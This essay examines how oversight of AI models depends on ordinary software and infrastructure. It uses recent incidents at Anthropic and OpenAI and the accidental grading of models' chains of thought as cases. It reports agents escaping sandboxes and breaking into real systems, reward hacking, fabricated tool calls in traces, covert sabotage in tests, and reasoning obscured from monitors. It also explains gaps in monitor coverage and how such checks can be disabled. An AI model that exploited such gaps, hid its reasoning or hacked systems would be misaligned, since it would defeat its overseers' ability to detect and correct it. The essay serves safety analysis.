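# How far human oversight of AI depends on ordinary software security

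## What oversight of an AI system is made of

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train large AI models, test them and deploy them, often internally before offering them to customers. Human oversight is people's ability to know what such a system is doing and to correct or stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Much of the worry about AI concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

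Overseers never look at a model directly. A model is an enormous table of numbers running on processors in a data centre. People see only what other programs display about it, such as logs, charts and alerts, and they intervene by typing commands that other programs carry out. A developer's infrastructure is the software, hardware configuration and procedures it uses to train, test, run and monitor its models. A fault in this infrastructure can mislead people about what a model is doing even when the model is behaving well.

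### What an overseer needs

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, borrow four requirements for an overseer from earlier research. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do, and causal power, the ability to change what the system does. She also needs self-control, meaning she isn't exhausted, drunk or under threat, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly.

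The paper then treats oversight as an IT application and maps its data flows. The AI system sends readings to the overseer. She passes them to an oversight IT system, which includes all the software she needs for her duties, and receives decision support back. She sends her interventions to the AI system. Simple technical failures can undermine the requirements for oversight. If the oversight software goes down, the overseer's epistemic access weakens. If the network between her and the AI system goes down, she loses causal power. Self-control also depends on security, because anyone with her stolen login can act as her.

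Ditz and colleagues consider attacks on systems already in use, for example in a hospital. But a crash or a wrong setting would cause the same losses without an attacker, and an AI developer also has to oversee training.

### The components

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) relies on graders, evaluations, sandboxes, access controls, monitors, logs and some way to stop a run to oversee its models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes in detail how these fit together at that company.

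Oversight starts in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader can be a short script that checks whether a piece of code works. It can also be another language model that reads transcripts and produces scores, which is how the safety group Redwood Research uses the word in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Developers express what they want through the grader, so if its code rewards something else, the model learns that instead. Before a training run, Anthropic checks its tasks for ways to score well without doing the work and for mismatches between the prompt's instructions and the behaviour that is rewarded. It fixed numerous problems that way, but it has not measured how effective the check is, and it knows that some bad tasks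 got through.

Graders can also damage one of the overseer's best sources of evidence, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that current models write before an answer or action. If a grader scores this text, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI therefore aims to keep graders away from it, and expects enough pressure of this kind to degrade monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the text.

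Before release, staff evaluate the model by running it through test tasks, with their own scoring code, to look for dangerous skills and bad behaviour. A pass means only that the model behaved well on those tasks in that setup, but people easily read more into it. After its models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. OpenAI similarly reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that its existing evaluations had not captured.

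Many of these tests, and much of the training, involve agents, which are models that act through tools, such as a command line or browser, over many steps. An agent's commands actually run, so developers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. On the company's other machines, access controls determine which people and programs may open each file or service. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve access to model weights (the numbers that make up the model), and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Automated tests check that new code hasn't broken the rules, for example that two machines meant to stay apart still can't exchange traffic.

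A monitor is a program or model that reads agents' activity and flags what looks harmful or unauthorized. Its coverage is the share of relevant activity that it reads. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's monitors covered all responses with extended reasoning that most of its staff received through the most common agent software. A second monitor, which also read the prompts, sampled 25% of exchanges in which those agents used tools and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. These percentages are settings that people chose and can change. By the end of August, the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

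Logs let people investigate later. Anthropic keeps them for every attempt in reinforcement learning and most attempts in evaluations, and notes that they help only if nobody has tampered with them. Stopping a run also depends on software, because an engineer has to cancel processes and revoke permissions across many machines.

People wrote and configured all of this, and they have to keep it working as the models and the company change. They make mistakes. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability.

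### Kinds of fault

In conversation all such faults are "bugs". The differences matter because the repairs differ.

- A bug is an error in software that makes it behave other than intended. An invented example: a logging routine cuts off every command after its thousandth character.
- A vulnerability is a bug or design flaw that lets someone, or an agent, do what the system should forbid. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used one to escape a sealed sandbox, as Anthropic recounts. Security people call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it when someone first exploits it.
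- A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in software that may itself be free of bugs. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, a testing partner's environment had internet access that should have been off.
- A procedural failure happens among people. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some flawed training tasks as false alarms after an automated monitor had correctly flagged them.

A programmer can patch a bug, but catching a wrong setting requires someone to verify the configuration before each run. Neither measure helps with a reviewer who approves flagged items without scrutiny. These failures also differ in what they require of the model, since an agent has to find and exploit a zero-day to get out but only has to use a connection that is already open.

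Any of the four can produce a silent failure, which gives no error message and leaves the system apparently working. The detection lag, the time between a failure and the moment the responsible people recognize it, can be long. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, states that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

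### One action, from instruction to reviewer

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up capacity on a shared computing cluster, and the agent decides to cancel a batch of jobs, some of which belong to other teams.

Her request goes first to a harness (also called a scaffold), the program that passes text to the model and acts on its output. The harness adds standing instructions, such as a rule to touch only the user's own jobs, and sends everything to a server that runs the model. If a fault in the harness drops the rule, no error appears, and people go on believing that the agent knew the limit. When it oversteps, they may conclude that the model is misaligned and look for the cause there instead of in the harness. They may also be wrong about which model answered, if the server is running a different version from the one that passed the tests.

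The model's reply is only text. It contains some chain of thought and then a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the command to run. Nothing has happened to the cluster yet, so this is the easiest moment to intervene. In its own evaluations, Anthropic now runs a classifier, a small detection program, that looks for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If a similar check for cluster commands crashed, and the harness let everything through when it got no answer, staff would assume that every command that ran had passed the check.

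The harness then runs the command under some account and inside some sandbox. The account's permissions determine whose jobs the command can cancel. If those permissions are broader than anyone remembers, a mistake could set several teams back a week, while people believe it could set the engineer back only an afternoon.

The harness also writes a log entry for each action. If it fails to write one, people will assume that no action took place. If the monitor takes its input from the log, the monitor, the human reviewer and any later investigator all lose the same evidence. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

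The monitor then checks this exchange if it is included in the sample. Staff will see no flags if the monitor has stopped working or if all the company's agents are behaving well. They can't tell which is the case unless someone regularly plants a known bad example and checks whether it gets flagged.

Flags are also filtered before they reach a person. For one of Anthropic's monitors, a second stage of filtering discarded 95% of the flags, and about 30 transcript summaries a week reached a researcher. These may not include the worst incidents of the week, though a reviewer would naturally assume they do. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline passed on neither. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on more serious kinds of risk.

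People have to act on the cases that reach them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces something concerning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This depends on a current phone list, someone being awake, and a pause command that reaches every copy of the agent. If the command misses a few copies, they keep running while the teams believe the activity has stopped. Even a complete pause does not restore the cancelled jobs, which is why Anthropic considers after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible damage.

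### Two older ideas from computer security

The US Air Force had a related problem around 1970. It wanted people with different security clearances to run their own programs on one shared computer, and any of these users might be hostile. Previously, operators had run one job at a time and guarded the room. Sharing replaced those visible controls with what Anderson (1972) called "logical and intangible program controls" in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*.

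The remedy that Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out with his panel is the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to touch data, a device or another program, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. (A reference monitor and the monitors described above share little beyond the word.)

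Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise a hostile user could disable it. It must always be invoked. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. He applied these requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day that several teams had already broken into. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check, even while doing work for a user, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism would have failed the third requirement, because it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

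Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any programs that bypass the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the mechanism itself. Security engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for all the components whose failure would break a guarantee. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on these components, whether or not the components deserve it.

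A trusted computing base is defined relative to a guarantee, so someone has to state the guarantee first. For an AI system, the natural place to state it is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the guarantee is that no agent in a certain test can reach the internet, the base consists of the sandbox, the machine it runs on, the network rules and whoever may edit them. The model is not part of the base, because a properly sealed sandbox holds regardless of what the model is trying to do. If the guarantee is that a person will know within an hour when an agent cancels another team's jobs, the base is much larger. It consists of the harness, the log, the sampling rate, the second-stage filter, the paging system and the engineer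 on call. If the monitor is a language model, its training is also part of the base.

Today's AI monitors mostly do badly on Anderson's requirements, though a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards was never meant to be a reference monitor. It can detect an action but not prevent it. A classifier that can block a tool call comes closer, since it sits between the request and the action. There has been progress on the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. OpenAI concedes that its earlier monitoring did not apply to all runs with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, from a certain level of capability upward, with detectors that run on every token (roughly, every word fragment) the model produces. On tampering, Anthropic wrote in April that its setup offered some simple ways to disable monitoring, which it thought Mythos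 Preview was unlikely to exploit.

A monitor that is itself a large language model seems unable to meet the size requirement, because nobody can test one completely. Anthropic instead measures how often its monitors catch sample attacks. This is useful, but Anderson had already noted the limits of a similar method, the "tiger teams" that the military sent to break into its own computers. Such a team can prove that a system has flaws, but if it finds none, he wrote, the system's security is unknown.

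## The argument that oversight is only as reliable as its software

Anderson's doubt about tiger teams belongs to a larger argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People oversee AI models through software.
2. Software as complex as this has defects.
3. Some of the defects fail silently.
4. Training pressure or a capable agent tends to find the defects.
5. So people can lose control of a model, or wrongly believe that they have it.

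### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is very hard to deny. Ditz and colleagues write that AI systems are still IT systems at their core, so old attack methods work on them too, and that oversight gives attackers another target. Even cutting the power by hand depends on software, because the person would do it in response to something she had read on a screen.

The premise that software has defects is just as hard to deny. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that every safety technique depends on fallible people writing code and on devices that can malfunction, so no technique can be arbitrarily reliable. But this alone proves very little, because some defects are as minor as a wrong colour on a dashboard. The premise matters only for defects in the trusted computing base of some guarantee, and a developer can try to keep that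 base small.

Research supports the premise about silence. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) looks for silent bugs in the code libraries used to build models, and notes that such bugs are more likely than crashes to persist in whatever people build on those libraries. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reviewed 1,168 issues on the public project page of TensorFlow, one of these libraries, and reproduced 77 silent bugs. The count leaves out silent bugs that nobody noticed, so it is not a failure rate.

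Most of these bugs seem to be outside the model. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks a model for errors before training starts. Of 18 silent training errors that another team had released, 15 were outside what the tool can check, because they were in places like data loading, transfers between processors and the coordination of many machines. One of the other three was a component that left dropout on during evaluation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training and should be off during testing. If it stays on, testers measure a noisier and probably weaker model than the one they will release, and may miss dangerous skills. The 18 errors are a small sample from a public collection, so they are weak evidence of how often a frontier developer's own code fails.

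The argument assumes that defects will be found. Suppose a grader has a flaw that one attempt in ten thousand hits by accident. Over a few hundred attempts the flaw will probably never matter, but over millions, some attempts will hit it and score well. Training then makes that behaviour more likely, so the next batch hits the flaw more often. This can happen without the model intending it, but a capable agent can also search for flaws deliberately. Dillingham argues in *Control Failure* that an agent has a reason to seek wider access and looser limits whatever its task is, because both make nearly every task easier.

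AI systems won't necessarily find every flaw, however, because training finds flaws that raise the score and an agent finds flaws that help with its task. A bug that makes a logging program delete its files a week too early may do neither, so it could go unnoticed for years.

Half of the conclusion, that people can wrongly believe they have control, doesn't need this premise. Software that is complex, has defects and fails silently is enough to cause that belief. For example, a monitor that crashed on Friday misleads the staff on Monday whether or not any model noticed the crash. Actual loss of control usually requires something to encounter the flaw.

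### Three claims of rising strength

The conclusion contains the word "can", and people hear very different things in it.

The argument's most modest claim is that software defects can undermine oversight. One well-documented case is enough to prove this, such as the internet connection that should have been off in Anthropic's tests.

A stronger claim is that defects can undermine oversight even when the model behaves well, because they corrupt training and measurement. Supporting this claim requires finding a fault that no model exploited and showing that it changed what a model learned or what people believed. It is easy to show that a fault changed what people believed. For example, Anthropic's contractors' chats went months without bioweapon filters, and people were wrong about this without any model misbehaving. It is much harder to show that a fault changed what a model learned. The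 clean test is to retrain the model without the fault and compare the two versions, which is expensive for a large model, so developers will often know that a fault affected training but can only guess how.

The strongest claim is that infrastructure defects are now a larger risk than misalignment. The clearest version concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. On his account basic lapses in monitoring, alerting and engineering made it possible, and he would look hard at the harness before reaching for an explanation in terms of alignment. Security executives said similar things in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). One of them,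 Aviv Nahum of Above Security, saw "preventable security mistakes" in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and no "autonomous rebellion". (People who sell security products may be quick to see security problems, though that doesn't make them wrong.)

Others interpreted the same events as misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the break-in as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi thinks that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough if models keep improving. He writes that developers would have to fix the training pipeline and that they don't know how.

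OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names two causes: training had reinforced cheating, and the monitors did not run on these evaluations. If an accident needs two causes, removing either one prevents it, so the accident doesn't show which cause is the larger risk. Comparing the risks would require counts of incidents with only an infrastructure fault, with only misalignment, and with both, as well as how severe each was. It would also require a forecast, since much of the worry about misalignment concerns models that don't exist yet. The public record offers nothing close to this. It is also skewed in ways that are hard to correct, because counts of known incidents miss silent failures and models that hide their aims well.

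The strongest claim is therefore unproven, as is its opposite. A reader judging whether a developer's models are under control does not need the strongest claim, because the middle claim is enough reason to ask for evidence about the infrastructure as well as the model.

### Why an embarrassing error could become a fatal one

The incidents so far have done limited damage. The best argument for taking them seriously anyway is in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which Mallen and Greenblatt wrote after Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed several models' chains of thought to grading. They concede that these models are not very dangerous and that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the chain of thought.

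The argument concerns a later period, in which developers expect AI systems to speed up AI research a great deal. They plan to manage it by measuring their models' capabilities and alignment, and perhaps to pause when the measurements look bad. This works only if they don't train on the behaviour they measure. Otherwise the model learns to do well on the measurement, which then reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. Developers can easily make this mistake by accident. For example, they use honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, to see how a model behaves when misconduct seems likely to go undetected. If similar examples slip into the training data, the model may learn to recognize the tests. If developers train away the cheating they notice, they may be left with a model that cheats in ways they don't notice. Training also rewards models for appearing to behave well,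 so it tends to hide the symptoms of these errors.

The same error does more damage as models improve. Missing a small share of traffic matters little today if no model is trying to exploit the gap. A more capable model might find the gap and use it, which would make the monitoring roughly as good as its weakest point. Developers will also hand more of the work to AI systems that may be sloppy or untrustworthy. Mallen and Greenblatt conclude that execution failures are mostly embarrassing now, but that this period is ending.

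Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, gave Scientific American a similar account of the July incident. He said OpenAI's testing was normal and that people in the field had done it for years, but that the models had become powerful enough for a failed evaluation to affect real systems.

"Could be fatal" does not specify how likely that outcome is. The reasoning shows only that a constant level of care becomes inadequate as the stakes rise, and developers might take more care. Mallen and Greenblatt themselves think that Anthropic tries harder on the parts of its safety plan that it considers central. However, this was at least the second independent accident of its kind at the company, and the first had not led to a process that prevented the next.

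### Model and infrastructure together

The table shows each combination of answers to the two questions that are repeatedly conflated in the argument. Infrastructure is "sound" if it does what the people relying on it believe it does.

| | Sound infrastructure | Unsound infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned model** | People can see what the model does and stop it. Ordinary mistakes remain. | Scores and alerts mislead people, accidents spread further, and faulty training may spoil the next model. |
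| **Misaligned model** | Monitors flag misbehaviour and people can intervene, for as long as the model can't get around them. | The model can misbehave unseen, and nobody knows that there is anything to stop. |

Mistakes still happen when the model is aligned and the infrastructure is sound. For example, an agent misreads a request and cancels another team's jobs. The log records the error, someone apologizes to the team, and the engineers tighten the permissions.

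If the same model runs on unsound infrastructure, the damage comes from accidents and bad decisions. For example, a bug can make a capability test score too low, so the company releases the model with weaker safeguards than it would have chosen. Outsiders can also exploit the flaws, for instance to steal the model's weights. A faulty grader can even make the next model misaligned by training it to do something nobody wanted. This is another reason to be wary of ranking software flaws against misalignment, since the first can cause the second.

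Researchers in AI control work on the case of a misaligned model on sound infrastructure. They try to design safeguards that hold even if the model is working against them. How far this can go is in dispute. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the thesis that control without alignment is enough. Whether infrastructure is sound also depends on the model. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold its successor, so a developer that deploys a new model can leave this cell of the table without changing any of the sandbox's code.

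If both have failed, people may not even be able to find out afterwards. Haldar's sharpest complaint about the July incident is that agents produced traces containing fake tool calls. He writes that whoever is being audited must not control the audit log.

The table also shows that a developer proves little by reporting a month without serious flags. Only a misaligned model on sound infrastructure would reliably produce alerts. A quiet month is compatible with the other three cells, including the worst one, a misaligned model on unsound infrastructure.

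### "An aligned model would not exploit a flaw"

This is correct but incomplete. Zvi's emphasis on training makes sense because the most frightening way for a bug to lead to a loss of control would mostly disappear if models never looked for flaws.

But many of the failures above can do harm without being exploited. A monitor that has stopped working or a wrong test score can mislead people by itself. A well-meaning agent can also do damage through a flaw it doesn't know about. For example, if testers tell an agent that it is attacking practice machines, but a wrong setting connects it to the internet, it may attack real companies while trying to do what it was asked. Axios gives roughly this account of Anthropic's incidents, in which models hacked real systems while trying to complete their intended security tests.

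The evidence that a model is aligned comes from training records, evaluations and monitoring, all of which run on the developer's infrastructure. It is therefore circular for the developer to excuse weak security in that infrastructure by saying the model is aligned.

Published safety cases don't rest on alignment alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case that claimed scheming (covertly working against the developer) could not lead to severe harm in any of the company's internal uses. DeepMind presented it as an inability case, which argues that the model isn't capable of the harm. But it made assumptions about oversight, so it was arguably a control case, which depends on safeguards working. According to the paper, no known safety case rules out harm in every setting on the grounds that the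 model is aligned.

### "Several layers make one flaw harmless"

The best objection to this argument is what engineers call defence in depth, in which each safeguard should catch what the previous one misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It calculates the chance that every layer misses a problem by multiplying the chances that each one does, provided that the layers fail independently.

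The protection gained from combining safeguards depends on how independently they fail. Dung and Mai calculate the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

Safeguards in real systems are neither fully independent nor fully dependent on one another, and even a small shared weakness can make them much more likely to fail together. In an example with invented numbers, three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, so all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose all three also depend on one component, such as a log they read, which fails 2% of the time and makes them all fail when it does. In the other 98% of cases, they fail together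 only by coincidence. The total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, nearly all of it due to the shared component. That is 21 times the rate for independent safeguards.

| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | 0.10% |
| The same three, with a shared component that fails 2% of the time | 2.10% |
| A fourth safeguard added, on the same component | 2.01% |
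| Three safeguards, each improved to fail 1% of the time | 2.00% |
| The original three, with the shared component improved to fail 1% of the time | 1.10% |

Adding a fourth safeguard or making each safeguard ten times better barely reduces total failures, but halving the failures of the shared component nearly halves the total.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would probably miss the effect of shared failures. Each safeguard would fail 11.8% of the time, counting both its own failures and the shared ones. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.16% chance that all three fail together, which is too low by a factor of about 13.

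The calculation also assumes that failures happen at random. A component that is down 2% of the time is down for about a week a year. If an agent can detect or cause this downtime, it can act then, so the chance that the component is down when the agent acts may be higher than 2%.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any component. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately in the hope of making different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and found that several versions together were still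 more reliable on average than one alone, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports substantial common failures in that experiment too. Something similar may hold for methods of making models safe. In a theoretical analysis that they call exploratory, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing, and found that the three techniques that are easiest to adopt shared almost all their weaknesses. None of the seven ways of failing was a software fault, so shared code would be an additional source of common failure.

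Layers help, since 2.1% is much better than 10%, but a developer has to show that they are separate. According to Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, the ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider has a dedicated safety system that can put the detector's equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls. Separation costs money and slows work, and developers may face pressure to reduce it as AI takes over more work. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* raises the possibility that AI workers will want to share one server where people would have used separate computers.

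### "Defects get found and fixed"

Most software improves as developers find and fix its faults. Anthropic and OpenAI found and published many of the faults described here themselves. Mallen and Greenblatt guess that a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the grading accident earlier, which suggests that better checking takes little time.

Bugs that cause obvious failures are more likely to be fixed. A bug that crashes a training run gets fixed that afternoon because nobody can work until it is, while one that silently drops one log entry in fifty stays in the code. After some years of diligent fixing, a disproportionate share of the remaining bugs are therefore silent ones.

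Developers also have to repair defects faster than agents can use them to do damage, and repairing known defects works badly when the agents keep looking for new ones. The newsletter Interconnects complains that the misbehaviour behind the July incident unfolded over months, that OpenAI in some cases did not know about the hacks for weeks, and that other leading developers are probably no better. OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had first exploited, but the agents regained internet access by another route on the day that, according to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuild was finished.

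People have learned from accidents with other dangerous technologies too. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov notes that the helium flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. CERN revised the analysis and changed the protections. It could do so because the accident was survivable and impossible to miss, whereas a silent failure in the oversight of a very capable model might go unnoticed and might not be survivable.

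Some damage also remains after the software is fixed, because patching a grader does not correct a model that has already learned from its faulty scores. Mallen and Greenblatt warn that later models could partly inherit a habit of obscured reasoning, because developers sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next.

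## Checking what the training process rewards

A model keeps what it learns from a faulty grader, so developers need to find the fault before training starts, or at least early in training. The best-documented faults involve the information given to the grader. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, graders received models' chains of thought, even though by then both companies intended to prevent this.

### Why graders should not see the reasoning

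Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. It can't find the error, so it writes in its chain of thought that it will make the program recognize the tests and print the expected answers. A grader that receives only the finished code may miss the trick and give a high score, but one that also receives the reasoning will find the plan and give a low score.

The second grader is better for a single attempt. Over many attempts, though, the model can avoid the low score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Both raise the score, so training may reinforce either. If the model learns to leave the cheating out of its chain of thought, monitors that read chains of thought will have less evidence of it.

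For the same reason, Anthropic keeps its training monitors and alignment audits out of training. It warns that supervising chains of thought could distort its evaluations even if the training tasks look quite different from the test tasks.

A model can hide some kinds of reasoning more easily than others. It does better on a hard maths problem if it writes out the steps, but it can leave out a remark about wanting to fool the grader without doing any worse. Redwood Research expects training against the chain of thought to affect mostly thoughts like that remark, which the model doesn't need to write down. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete picture, but it found no sign that Mythos Preview reliably hides long step-by-step reasoning. The evidence most at risk is therefore incidental remarks, such as a stray mention of a goal nobody intended,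 which people looking for misalignment want to keep.

### The exposures at Anthropic

Claude Opus 4's chain of thought reached the training signal in 2025. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities, because Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether to avoid training against the reasoning. A software test would not have helped, since nobody had told the engineers what to test for.

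By December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had added a paragraph to the system card for Opus 4.5 (the developer's document describing the model and its tests) to clarify that it had still not trained on the chain of thought. In the system card for Opus 4.6, published in early 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that parts of the training pipeline for earlier models could in principle have penalized some unwanted content in the chain of thought.

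The same card disclosed that a technical error had let the reward signal take the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). All the affected episodes involved a simulated user who asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate share came late in training.

Then, in April 2026, Anthropic reported a much bigger error. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computes rewards had access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks were of three kinds: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. (Anthropic gives the 8% for Mythos Preview, while Redwood Research applies it to all three models.)

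When Anthropic disclosed the tiny leak in Opus 4.6, another leak, probably hundreds of times larger, had already affected the same model. The disclosed figure may well have been accurate for the error it described, but it didn't cover errors that nobody had found yet. A careful reader of that system card would have concluded that Anthropic had found and measured its problem, and a reader can't tell from such a figure how hard anyone looked for other errors.

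Reports of such accidents continued after the April disclosure. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's post put the share of affected episodes at 7.8% for Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "technical errors" that affected about 0.1% of episodes. That is a large improvement, but still roughly ten times the share in the first accident.

In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood Research suggests that this kept happening because many groups at Anthropic build training tasks in parallel, each can make the mistake independently, and nobody was responsible for checking that all of them had avoided it. This would fit with the error being confined to three kinds of task.

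It is less clear how often the reasoning changed a score. One commenter on Redwood Research's post argued that the reasoning was irrelevant in these tasks, because a spreadsheet is right or wrong whatever the model was thinking when it made it. Another replied that developers often use a second model to score attempts against a broad list of good behaviours, and that such a model would naturally penalize a stated plan to cheat. There is some support for the second view, since Anthropic says the code with access to the reasoning in some cases included preference models, which are trained to predict which of several responses people would prefer.

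### What the exposure did to the models

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Some results from SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, look suspicious. Testers tell an agent to complete both a long ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%, which it interpreted as a real improvement in stealth. Mythos Preview then became the first Claude model to complete some side tasks undetected while writing long chains of thought. It succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

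The error may explain the drop, since Opus 4.6 had it and Opus 4.5, as far as anyone has reported, did not, but the evidence from later models is mixed. In a test of controllability, Anthropic asks a model to follow an instruction inside its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, while it answers difficult exam questions. A high score is worrying because a model that can edit its reasoning on request might also edit it to mislead a monitor. Scores peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, as one would expect if the error were to blame. But they fell again with Opus 4.7, which had almost as much exposure as Mythos Preview if the commenter's 7.8% is right.

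These models also differ in size, data and much else, so a comparison of four or five of them can't isolate one cause.

Anthropic ran the controllability test on Opus 4.8 to look for damage from its smaller leak, and the model scored among the lowest of those tested. A second test used maths and physics questions that have only a few known routes to the answer. A model that answers correctly has presumably taken one of these routes, so a judge model can check whether that route appears in the reasoning. Opus 4.8 did about as well as other recent Claude models. Anthropic also tried tests that change the question and look for a matching change in the reasoning, but the effects on recent models were too small to be informative.

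These results are reassuring about reasoning that a model needs to solve a problem, but they provide much less evidence about the stray remarks that training against the reasoning is most likely to remove.

### OpenAI's accident

When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic in the spring of 2026, it cited OpenAI as the better example. It applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in protecting its models' chains of thought, because the models wrote quite openly about their intent to misbehave and because Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff were putting a lot of effort into protecting them.

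OpenAI then built a system that detects this kind of training automatically and scanned its earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the company's account, the scan found that some graders had received the reasoning of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes. Staff effort and candid models had been reasonable grounds for praise, but neither could rule out a leak of that size.

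OpenAI argued that the accident had probably done little harm, because graders that received the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that did not, and because its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, and found the measure unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

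Redwood mostly agreed, judging that this evidence removed 80% of the concern the accident had added about deploying these models. The remaining 20% comes from effects that are too small for OpenAI's comparison to detect but might still matter in a very large training run.

OpenAI tested whether the reasoning influenced the scores by comparing graders that received it with graders that did not. As a baseline, it compared two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. The two comparisons showed similar levels of agreement. But Redwood points out that if the baseline graders disagreed 3% of the time, the test could miss an influence on 1% of scores.

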